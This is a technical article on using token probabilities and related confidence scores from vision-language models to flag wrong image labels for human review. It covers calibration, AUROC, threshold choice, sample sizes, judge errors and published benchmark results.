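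A score can also rank labels perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If every right label scores 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20, the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.25 finds every error, but the calibration error is 0.65. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for reporting both ranking and calibration. Ranking matters more for deciding which labels to review. Calibration matters for reading the score as a probability, for instance to estimate how many errors a batch contains. If calibrated scores average 0.92 over 1,000 labels, about 80 of those labels should be wrong.

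### What temperature scaling can change

Temperature scaling is the usual fix for poor calibration. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) describes the standard form, which chooses the softmax temperature, T, using held-out data with known answers.

People can apply the same idea to a finished score, one number per label. They convert the score to odds, raise the odds to the power 1/T and convert back. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. The five scores in the example change from 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.81, 0.75, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.45. With the same two groups, the calibration error falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The order of the labels doesn't change, with "truck" still above "sofa", so the AUROC, the Spearman correlation, the risk-coverage curve and the prediction rejection ratio also stay the same.

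This holds for any positive T because the conversion preserves the order of the scores. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the equivalent result for classifiers with two outcomes. The threshold must change with the scores, but the same labels fall below it.

Applying the temperature to the token probabilities before computing the score can change the ranking of the labels. Suppose one label's token has a probability of 0.60 and ten alternatives have 0.04 each, while another label's token has 0.55 and a single alternative has 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the first label's probability falls to 0.28 and the second's to 0.53, which reverses their order. The first falls further because the higher temperature raises the probability of all ten weak alternatives, and their combined gain is much larger than that of the single strong alternative.

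It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example of such a swap, where scores of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. It argues that swaps are too rare to be useful because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems too strong, since the order can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the one where the scores are equal. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that risk-coverage curves did change with the scale of the logits and that no scale is the natural one.

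Experimental results also conflict. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Lamb and colleagues found that one well-chosen temperature improved both calibration and ranking for three language models answering short questions. However, their scores came from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning, so the temperature also affected which answers the models gave.

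Temperature scaling is easy to try on saved log-probabilities. Dividing them by T, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T, though only approximately if the interface returned just the top 20 tokens. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* chooses T by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which makes more sense here than choosing it by calibration.

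### How many errors a review catches

An AUROC does not directly say how many errors a review will find. Suppose a collection has 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and people review the 200 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of right and wrong labels follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The AUROC then determines the distance between the distributions, and the rest follows:

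| AUROC | Errors among the 200 reviewed | Errors among the other 800 | Reviews needed to catch 90 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 20 | 10% | 900 |
| 0.65 | 36 | 8% | 782 |
| 0.80 | 57 | 5% | 573 |
| 0.90 | 76 | 3% | 358 |

A score with an AUROC of 0.65 nearly doubles the errors found per hour of review, but it leaves 64 of the 100 errors unfound, and catching 90 of them would mean reviewing more than three quarters of the collection. Even with an AUROC of 0.90, 124 of the 200 reviewed labels are right. When errors are rare, most of the labels sent for review can be right even if the AUROC is high. This is one reason *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers the area under the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data. With wrong labels as the target, precision is the share of reviewed labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors found.

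Real scores may not follow the normal distributions, which were assumed for convenience. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong labels score below every right label and that the other 50 have the same score distribution as the right ones. The AUROC is 0.75. Reviewing 200 labels finds about 58 errors, compared with 50 under normal distributions with the same AUROC. But catching 90 errors takes about 810 reviews instead of 656, because after the first 50 reviews the score is no better than chance. The risk-coverage curve would show this difference, so it is worth plotting before choosing a threshold.

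### Choosing the threshold

If a team can review only a fixed share of the labels, that share determines the threshold. A team that can review 20%, for example, sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores and uses the checked sample to estimate how many errors will remain.

A round-number threshold, such as reviewing every label with a score below 0.90, may not keep the error rate under a chosen maximum. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, tested that rule on three text-labelling tasks, using GPT-4o's verbalized confidence and aiming for at most 5% errors in the finished dataset. The rule left errors in 3.0% of labels for the political bias of articles, 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1% for headlines' stance on global warming. A threshold of 0.95 met the target on all three tasks, but only 2.7% of the misinformation labels could skip review.

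Their alternative uses the checked sample to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts the checked labels that are wrong and score above it, divides by the size of the whole sample, and adds a margin for chance. If 15 of 500 checked labels are wrong and above the threshold, the estimate is 3.0% and a simple 95% upper bound is about 4.3%, so the threshold is acceptable for a target of 5%. With 20 such labels, the estimate is 4.0% but the bound is about 5.4%, so people would have to review more labels. Experts then label everything below the chosen threshold.

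Candès and colleagues also tried this on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a conventional classifier whose labels disagreed with the dataset's reference labels 21.7% of the time. On average, 60% of the images needed no expert label, and the error stayed at or below 4.7% in 95% of 1,000 repetitions. The fixed cut-off of 0.90 did at least as well on this dataset, with about the same share of images needing no expert label and an error of 3.2%, but nobody could have known this without checked labels.

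These percentages refer to the whole dataset after experts have labelled the doubtful part. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, instead limit the share of errors among the labels that nobody reviews. If reviewers fix every error they see, the 24 errors left in the example with an AUROC of 0.90 make up 3% of the 800 unreviewed labels but 2.4% of the whole dataset. Anyone setting an error target should specify which share it limits.

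Huang and colleagues' method compares each new label with the wrong labels in the checked sample. It computes roughly what share of those known errors had a score at least as high. A small share means the new label is more confident than most errors. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and the method accepts 800 of 1,000 new labels, using a cut-off that 40% of known errors would pass. About 40 of the 100 new errors should then pass too, which is 5% of the 800. The method selects the largest set of labels for which this estimate stays within the target error rate. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for the method it was tested against. The guarantee applies to the average over many samples, so a single batch can exceed the target.

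Both methods assume that the checked labels represent the rest, so a new prompt, model version or image source requires a new test.

The final check uses fresh labels from the second part of the sample because the best combination of nine scores and twenty thresholds tried on the same 500 labels will look good partly by luck. The check gives a fair estimate of the error rate only if the score and threshold are fixed beforehand. The estimate also needs an interval. If 9 of 300 fresh labels above the threshold are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the result is not enough to promise an error rate below 5%.

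### How many labels to check

The number of wrong labels in the sample matters more than its total size. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the measured AUROC is 0.75, a common approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Labels checked | Wrong labels among them | Interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

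A sample of 100 checked labels is too small to tell whether the score is nearly useless or excellent. A few hundred are enough for a rough decision about whether to use it. Choosing between two scores whose AUROCs differ by 0.02 takes far more, although computing both on the same labels helps because they then share much of the chance variation.

A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) drew 1,000 new samples with replacement from the original cases, computed the AUROC of each, and took the range of the middle 95% of the values. It skipped samples with only one outcome, since AUROC compares pairs of cases with different outcomes. Intervals for small groups may be unreliable. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which also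 concerns clinical models, one common type of 95% interval contained the true value less often than it should until groups had about 100 cases.

When errors are rare, reviewers can find more of them by checking a larger share of the low-scoring labels. Suppose they check half of the low-scoring labels and one in twenty of the others. To correct for the uneven checking, they count each error found in the low-scoring group as 2 and each error found in the other group as 20. Without this weighting, the estimated error rate would be too high, and the AUROC could be too high or too low. The method of Candès and colleagues allows such weighting.

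### When a language model checks the labels

Having a second model judge the labels is much cheaper than having people do it. The judge will make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on whether they are related to the score.

Random mistakes by the judge make a good score look worse. If the judge errs with probability p, the measured AUROC is the true AUROC times (1 − 2p), plus p, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025). A true value of 0.90 becomes 0.86 when the judge errs on 5% of labels. But the formula is exact only when right and wrong labels are equally common, and the loss is larger when wrong labels are rare. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a judge with a 5% error rate calls about 45 right labels wrong and 5 wrong labels right. Almost a third of the labels it calls wrong are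 then actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.77.

Mistakes that correlate with the score are worse, because they can make a bad score look good. In the five-label example, suppose the judge is a similar model that also mistakes the object for a truck. It marks "truck" as right, so the test misses this confident error. The only remaining error is "fox", and the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1.

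*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this involving answer length. The study tested eight scores with seven ways of judging text answers. Several automatic text-matching measures favoured short answers, as does sequence probability, so the two agreed for a reason unrelated to whether the answers were correct. An answer's token count looked like a competitive confidence score under those measures, but it came last when language models judged the answers. Four people checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them better than the other measures did. The same thing could happen with image labels if strict matching rejects "red panda cub" because the reference label is "red panda".

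The choice of judge can make a score look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the judging method that made each score look best. The lowest token probability was among the top three scores in 50% of comparisons when they could choose the method this way, but in 12.5% when they averaged over several judges. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results. In their tests, using four judges gave about half as much variation as using one.

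But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues advise comparing a judge's answers with human answers before using it on a new task. For image labels, that comparison should include many high-confidence labels, because shared mistakes do the most damage there.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Human labels can spoil the test too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports a fresh annotation of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. On the images with a valid class, the corrected labels changed the measured accuracy of three recent models as follows:

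| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |

Qwen3-VL's error rate fell from 29% against the original labels to 23% against the checked labels. About a fifth of its apparent errors disappeared, partly because the checked labels allow any of several valid answers. A test against the original labels would have penalized a score for giving these correct answers high confidence.

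When an image contains several valid objects, the model may split its probability between two right answers, as with the car and the bus in a list. The split affects the score and can put a correct label in the review queue. Correcting the reference labels reveals these false alarms but doesn't prevent them.

Making better reference labels was harder than the researchers expected. Seven trained annotators studied related classes together, agreed on definitions and asked each other about difficult images, but the group still had to revise its guidelines several times. Some mistakes would have remained after any vote among non-experts. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks nearly identical. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

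At an earlier stage of the project, Kisel and colleagues tested how reliable the corrections were by having annotators recheck images where the new labels contradicted the original ones. The annotators saw the old label, the new label and the predictions of two models in random order, without being told which was which. Among single-label images where GPT-4o had also disagreed with the new label, they found the first correction completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. These were some of the hardest images in the set, so the figure is weak evidence about the typical label. It does suggest that disputed labels need a second check, preferably with the source of each candidate label hidden, as in this study. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* acknowledges that seeing model predictions may still nudge annotators towards them.

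Rechecking only the disputed labels would introduce its own bias, because it can find labels wrongly counted as errors but not those wrongly counted as correct. The second check should also include a few labels on which the model and the checker agree.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Some images have no single right answer. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets in which ten people answered each question and stated whether they were sure. When asked the colour of some uniforms, five people said navy blue, three said blue and white, and two said black. The usual accuracy measure gives full marks to any answer that at least three people gave, so "navy blue" and "blue and white" both get full marks and "black" gets two thirds.

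Lan and colleagues multiply those marks by the average certainty of the people who gave the answer, counting "yes" as 0.99, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.01. "Navy blue" gets 0.99, "blue and white" 0.83 and "black" 0.17. This keeps information that would be lost in a majority vote, but the three certainty values are a convention. Calculating an AUROC also still requires someone to decide what counts as right.

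Two people can check each label independently, and any labels they disagree on can be recorded as disputed. The AUROC can then be computed three times, with the disputed labels counted as right, counted as wrong and left out. If the three results differ a lot, a clearer labelling guideline will probably help more than a better confidence score. If the purpose of the labels depends on the disputed distinction, those images may deserve human review whatever their score.

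### When classes have different error rates

Combining all classes in one test can make a score look better than it is. Suppose a model labels 500 images "cat", 10 of them wrongly, and 500 images "snake", 200 of them wrongly. It gives every cat label a score of 0.95 and every snake label 0.60. Within each class the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are tied. Over both classes together it is 0.79, because most wrong labels are snakes and most right ones are cats. The score reflects only the higher error rate for snakes, which a table of error rates would also show, and doesn't help find which snake labels are wrong.

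Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the combined AUROC as an average:

combined AUROC = λ × AUROC within classes + (1 − λ) × AUROC between classes

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same class, about 0.39 in the example. Bulut applied the formula to mathematics problems instead of image classes. Earlier work had reported that, after only a few tokens, a language model's internal signals predict whether an attempt will succeed. In a close reconstruction of that work, the AUROC was 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. The signals apparently reflected which problems were hard.

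Combining classes can also make a good score look poor. If snake labels score 0.95 when right and 0.90 when wrong, and cat labels score 0.60 when right and 0.50 when wrong, the AUROC is 1 within each class but only 0.41 overall. Something similar could happen with mean token probability if the difficult classes have long names, which tend to raise the mean.

It therefore helps to report the AUROC within each class as well as the combined AUROC, merging rare classes that have too few errors, and to compare the score with a ranking based only on each class's error rate. If the score works well within classes but poorly overall, a separate threshold for each class can fix the problem. Candès and colleagues used a small checked sample to correct the scores for each group of articles in their political-bias data, and the share of labels that needed no expert rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

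The result can also change with the mix of classes. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that one score can have a higher AUROC than another within every group, and in every mixture of two groups, but a lower one when more groups are combined. A score chosen on a collection that is mostly cats therefore needs retesting before use on a collection that is mostly snakes.

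## How well the score picks out one model's wrong answers

In published tests, a plain average of token probabilities or entropies usually separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, but not by much. Hoche and colleagues tested seven open models with about 2 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of questions about images. OK-VQA requires outside knowledge. In VizWiz, blind people took the photographs and asked the questions. VQA-RAD has clinical questions about radiology images, and AdVQA has questions that people wrote to make models answer wrongly. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each answer agreed in meaning with any reference answer.

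Averaged over the seven models, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.627 on OK-VQA, 0.650 on VizWiz, 0.642 on VQA-RAD and 0.612 on AdVQA.

In the earlier review example, with 100 errors among 1,000 answers, an AUROC of 0.63 means that checking the 200 least confident answers finds about 34 errors, compared with 20 for a random check. Finding 90 of the 100 errors takes about 800 checks. The score is worth using if people can only check a small share of the answers, but it is little help if they need to find nearly all the errors.

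The score didn't work well for any of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The AUROC ranged from 0.556, for Qwen3.5-2B on AdVQA, to 0.696, for Idefics-9B on VQA-RAD. Using perplexity instead of entropy changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.01 in any combination.

Random mistakes by the judge may have lowered these figures, but probably not by much. If Llama misjudged 10% of answers, and right and wrong answers were equally common, the true AUROC would be about 0.67 where the measured one was 0.63, which is still weak.

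### Giving more weight to tokens that depend on the image

Hoche and colleagues assume that the tokens that depend most on the image matter most, and weight each token's entropy accordingly. Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question, and the software saves its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token.
2. The software runs the model on the same question and answer without the image. At each token, it compares the new probabilities with the old ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and at most 0.69 nats.
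3. At one layer of the network, the software measures how much attention the model pays to the image when it predicts each token. Attention weights determine how much information the layer takes from each part of the input, so the software adds up the weights on the image.
4. It divides each token's divergence by the total divergence over the answer, and does the same for attention. Each token now has two shares.
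5. It multiplies the shares by two whole numbers between 0 and 5, adds them to get the token's weight, multiplies the weight by the token's entropy, and sums the results over the answer.

In the earlier "red panda" example, the entropy was 0.85 nats at "red" and 0.06 at "panda". Suppose that removing the image changes the prediction of "red" by a divergence of 0.40 and that of "panda" by 0.02, and that attention to the image is 0.30 at "red" and 0.20 at "panda". "Red" then has 95% of the divergence and 60% of the attention. If both shares count equally, the weighted average entropy is 0.67 nats, compared with 0.45 for the plain average, because the uncertainty about which animal it is counts for more.

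For a one-token answer, both shares are 1, so the weighting multiplies the entropy of every such answer by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The method therefore helps little when most labels are single tokens such as "bus".

These are the AUROCs averaged over the seven models. The times include writing the answer:

| Score | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per answer |
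|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| Weighted by attention to the image | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 1.21 |
| Weighted by the effect of removing the image | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 1.32 |
| Weighted by both | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |

The full method scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than plain entropy on each of the four question sets. In the example with 1,000 answers, this would raise the number of errors found in 200 checks from about 34 to 37. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, scored between 0.632 and 0.664 but took 4.69 seconds per answer.

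Most of the gain comes from the attention weights. Weighting only by the effect of removing the image was no better than plain entropy on average, although it helped on VizWiz. Attention weights are available only to people who run the model themselves, so others would miss most of the gain.

The method also needs some labelled examples to choose the layer and the two whole numbers. About 100 were enough when Hoche and colleagues checked two models on two question sets. When they used one setting per model for all four question sets, the gain in AUROC over plain entropy was between 0.011 and 0.039, depending on the model. The smallest gain, for Qwen3.5-2B, could be chance, because it was below the standard deviation of 0.015 for each of the two AUROCs.

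Two further experiments tested the assumption behind the weights. In one, the researchers ranked each answer's tokens by how much they depended on the image, split them in half and computed the mean entropy of each half. The entropy of the more image-dependent half separated right from wrong answers better on average. This supports giving those tokens more weight, although many answers to such questions have only a few tokens to split.

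The other experiment hid parts of the image from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQA-RAD and recomputed the probabilities of the tokens in its answers. Mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.687 with the full image, 0.629 with a random 10% of the visual tokens hidden, and 0.569 with the 10% that received the most attention hidden. Much of the score's ability to detect errors therefore depends on a small part of the image. The test covers only one model and 500 questions, and masked images are unlike those the model trained on, but the drop to 0.569 is too large to dismiss as chance.

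### Learning the score from checked answers

Someone with enough checked answers can train a small network to predict which answers are right instead of choosing a formula. Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *HARMONY*, trained such a network, with 113 million parameters, on three inputs:

- the text of the question and the answer
- the probability of each token in the answer
- the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes internally for each token of the question and answer

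The network is based on VisualBERT, an older model that reads text together with image features. It outputs one number per answer, and training pushes that number up for right answers and down for wrong ones. To decide which answers were right, the researchers had GPT-3.5 compare each one with the reference answers and counted it as right if it matched at least one.

They compared the learned score with length-normalized confidence, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. The tests used VizWiz and A-OKVQA, whose questions require reasoning and general knowledge. These are the AUROCs:

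| Model | A-OKVQA, plain average | A-OKVQA, HARMONY | VizWiz, plain average | VizWiz, HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.746 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.873 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.756 | 0.887 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.741 | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.866 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.655 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.875 |

The average gain in AUROC was 0.10 on A-OKVQA and 0.13 on VizWiz, several times the gain from weighting tokens by their reliance on the image. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 would increase the number of errors found in 200 checks from about 46 to 62.

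Mushtaq and colleagues also removed inputs to see which ones mattered. For LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the token probabilities raised it to 0.80, adding the hidden states instead raised it to 0.81, and using all three gave 0.84. The plain average had 0.78, so even without hidden states, a network can get slightly more out of the token probabilities if it is also given the words they belong to.

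On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the learned score reached 0.97 for LLaVA-13B, compared with 0.82 for the plain average. Part of the gap may come from combining easy and hard questions, as in the earlier example of cats and snakes. PathVQA mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones, and the network can detect which kind it is scoring.

A score with a high AUROC may also let few answers skip review. If at most 10% of accepted answers are allowed to be wrong, HARMONY could accept 61% of LLaVA-7B's answers on A-OKVQA but only 16% on VizWiz, even though its AUROC was higher on VizWiz. This is probably because the model gets far more VizWiz questions wrong.

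The main drawback is the need for labelled data. In a test with LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, the network needed about 2,000 checked answers to match the plain average, and about 6,000 to beat two other learned scores. At ten seconds per answer, 6,000 checks take about 17 hours. That is worthwhile for a collection of several hundred thousand labels, but for one of 5,000 it would be easier to check everything.

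The learned score may also need retraining when the questions change. When the researchers trained it on A-OKVQA and mixed OK-VQA questions into the test, its AUROC fell. But the plain average got worse too, and HARMONY still did better than the other scores they tested.

A method called MTRE uses the model's raw scores for the whole vocabulary at each of the first ten tokens. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, trained a small network to turn the raw scores at each token into a probability p that the answer is right. The software then adds up the evidence:

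total = Σ log(p / (1 − p))

If three tokens give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, the terms are 0.41, 0.85 and −0.85. Their sum is 0.41, which is above zero, so the method accepts the answer. Adding the terms treats each token as independent evidence, but several tokens may reflect the same clue, which the method then counts more than once.

Using more than the first token helped on some tasks. MTRE had an average AUROC of 0.92 when four older models counted overlapping circles in simple drawings, compared with 0.87 for a classifier trained on the first token alone. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, both had 0.71. Zollicoffer and colleagues report average gains of 9.4 AUROC points over the first-token classifier and 12.1 points over asking the model whether its answer is true. They did not test MTRE against a plain average of token probabilities, so these gains can't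 be compared with HARMONY's.

MTRE trained on far fewer examples than HARMONY: 200 for a set of deceptive questions, 220 for a set of unsafe requests and about 750 at a time for MathVista. But these tasks are narrow, and the same program produced the training and test drawings, so the results don't show that 200 examples would be enough for a varied photo collection.

A score can also be computed before the model writes anything. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, trained classifiers on the internal states of eight models as they read the image and question. The AUROC reached 0.93 for three of the models, but the best for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 0.79. Such a score can only predict whether the model is likely to fail on a question. It can't compare different answers to the same question, which token probabilities might be able to do.

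*Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) stays closer to the ordinary score by training simple classifiers on the token probabilities and, optionally, on a second set of probabilities for the same text without the image or the prompt. The second set measures how predictable the words are from language alone, so the classifier can learn to discount words that would have been likely with any image.

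### Real and invented objects in captions

For labels taken from captions or lists, it is more useful to know whether the score is lower at objects the model made up. Ha, Baek and So (2026) measured this in *First Logit Boosting* for LLaVA-1.5 on the 1,004 images of AMBER, which tests whether models invent objects. The mean entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible tokens, was 3.27 at 589 nouns for invented objects and 1.95 at 2,949 nouns for real ones.

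Part of that large difference probably comes from grammar. In the same captions, the mean entropy was 3.19 for nouns after "a" and 2.00 for nouns after "the", a gap almost as large as the one between invented and real objects. "A" often introduces a new object, while "the" often refers back to one already mentioned, which makes the noun easier to predict. Invented objects also made up 23% of the nouns after "a" that could be classified as real or invented, compared with 6% after "the". Comparing only first mentions would therefore be more informative.

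Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, made that comparison. They had six models describe 5,000 COCO photographs and scored each object at the first token of its first mention. They compared entropy with a deliberately crude alternative, the position of the word in the caption, which ignores both the image and the probabilities:

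| Model | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of word position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.734 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.736 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.825 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.658 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.797 |

Word position picked out wrong answers better than entropy did for every model, probably because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later. Position is therefore a useful baseline for captions, but an unreliable one. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious things first, position was no better than the token scores at finding invented objects. A team that uses a score on lists or captions should at least check that it adds information beyond word order.

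Entropy also misses some kinds of invented objects more than others. The researchers replaced each photograph with a blank grey image and checked whether the model still predicted the same invented object. If it did, the model probably inferred the object from the text, as when it predicts a fork after an earlier mention of a plate. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, methods that use internal signals were clearly better than token scores at finding these text-driven inventions. Token scores did about as well as the other methods at finding inventions that disappeared with the blank image.

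The token scores did depend on the image, though. When the researchers used the blank image to score the original captions, the scores found inventions no better than chance.

A token score that is weak on its own can still be useful as one input among several. One classifier for LLaVA-1.5-13B used word position and five internal signals. Adding entropy and the word's log-probability as inputs raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.71.

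### Why the results vary

The AUROC of mean token entropy depends on both the model and the questions. Ta and colleagues report these results for three models:

| Model | A-OKVQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.635 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.581 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.577 |

Qwen3-VL's score was much more useful on one of the two question sets than on the other, although the sets are similar. Gemma 3 had the lowest AUROC on both, but on another set, made up of misleading images that can lead models to answer from memory, its AUROC was 0.694 and Qwen2.5-VL's was 0.537. It would therefore be a mistake to pick a model because its confidence score worked well on someone else's questions.

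The score was nearly useless on VILP, where the wording of the question suggests an answer that the image contradicts. The AUROC was 0.507 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.528 for Gemma 3.

Ordinary labelling may be easier than most of these tests. Welch and colleagues found a prediction rejection ratio of about 0.71 for cat and dog breeds. This probably corresponds to an AUROC of around 0.8, since a ratio of 0.67 went with an AUROC of 0.78 in Mushtaq and colleagues' results for LLaVA-13B. Naming the main animal in a clear photograph is closer to a typical labelling job than answering a clinical question about a scan, so Hoche and colleagues' averages of 0.61 to 0.65 may be too low for such a job.

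Longer answers dilute the average, and they also change the probabilities themselves. Ha and colleagues found that as a caption went on, the model gave lower probabilities to words for real objects and higher probabilities to words for invented ones. They attribute this to the growing distance between the image, which comes at the start of the input, and the word the model is predicting. If they are right, a review threshold chosen on short labels would let through too many errors near the end of long lists.

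The AUROC also depends on the rule for marking answers right or wrong. On A-OKVQA, Ta and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.63 for the plain average of token probabilities, while Mushtaq and colleagues measured between 0.66 and 0.78. The marking rule is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two studies also used different models and slightly different averages. But Mushtaq and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched any one annotator's, and under that rule a disputed answer can count as right when a stricter rule would mark it wrong. A stricter rule would be a better test for someone who needs "navy blue" and "black" to be separate labels.

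## Whether more confident models are more accurate

A score can be useful for finding one model's errors even if it doesn't show which of two models labels more accurately. Suppose two models label the same 100 images, choosing one of four permitted labels for each image. Each model splits the probability it doesn't give to its chosen label evenly among the other three.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
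| Right labels | 60 | 80 |
| Score when right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Score when wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean score | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |

Within each model, every wrong label scores below every right one, so reviewing the lowest-scoring labels would find all the errors. But model A is more confident than model B and makes twice as many errors. Keeping the more confident label for each image would mean keeping A's every time. A shared review threshold also fails, since at 0.85 people would check all of B's labels and none of A's. Pooling both models' labels gives an AUROC of only 0.62.

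Average confidence can vary between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lowering the temperature makes a model look more confident without changing its labels, and training can similarly make one model's probabilities sharper than another's. Two studies of vision-language models had conflicting results on how often this matters in practice.

### Four models on underwater photographs

Yousaf and colleagues studied whether vision-language models could help underwater robots collect rubbish. They tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters each on 15,822 images, 7,212 from the TrashCan dataset and 8,610 from the SeaClear dataset. Software reduced each reply to any of the classes animal, vegetation, object and trash. The F1 scores below are calculated from all labels pooled together, so the common classes affect them most.

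| Model | F1 | Mean margin | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

LLaVA also had the highest mean top-token probability, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for both InstructBLIP and DeepSeek-VL2. Yousaf and colleagues conclude that high confidence does not necessarily indicate high performance, and that people should choose a model by its performance and calibration rather than its confidence.

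Ranking the four models by margin gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by F1. If confidence and quality were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in 24. The F1 ranking could also easily change, because the scores form two nearly tied pairs. On SeaClear alone, LLaVA did better than Qwen2.5-VL, 0.49 to 0.44. There is stronger evidence that the most confident model was one of the two worst.

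The advice about calibration is less well supported than the table suggests. The paper's formula for calibration error compares confidence with F1 instead of accuracy, but the results are marked "Jaccard", which is the number of labels that the model and the reference share, divided by the number that either gave. The figures fit Jaccard better than F1. LLaVA's mean probability of 0.88 minus its Jaccard score of 0.29 is 0.59, close to the reported 0.58, while F1 would give about 0.43. For InstructBLIP, F1 would give about 0.10 instead of 0.25.

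With either measure, the best model was almost certain to have the best calibration. All four models had mean probabilities well above their Jaccard scores, and the scores varied twice as much as the probabilities. If every model had a mean probability of 0.80, InstructBLIP would still have had the smallest gap between probability and score. The link between calibration and performance therefore comes mostly from how calibration is calculated, and it gives no extra help in choosing a model.

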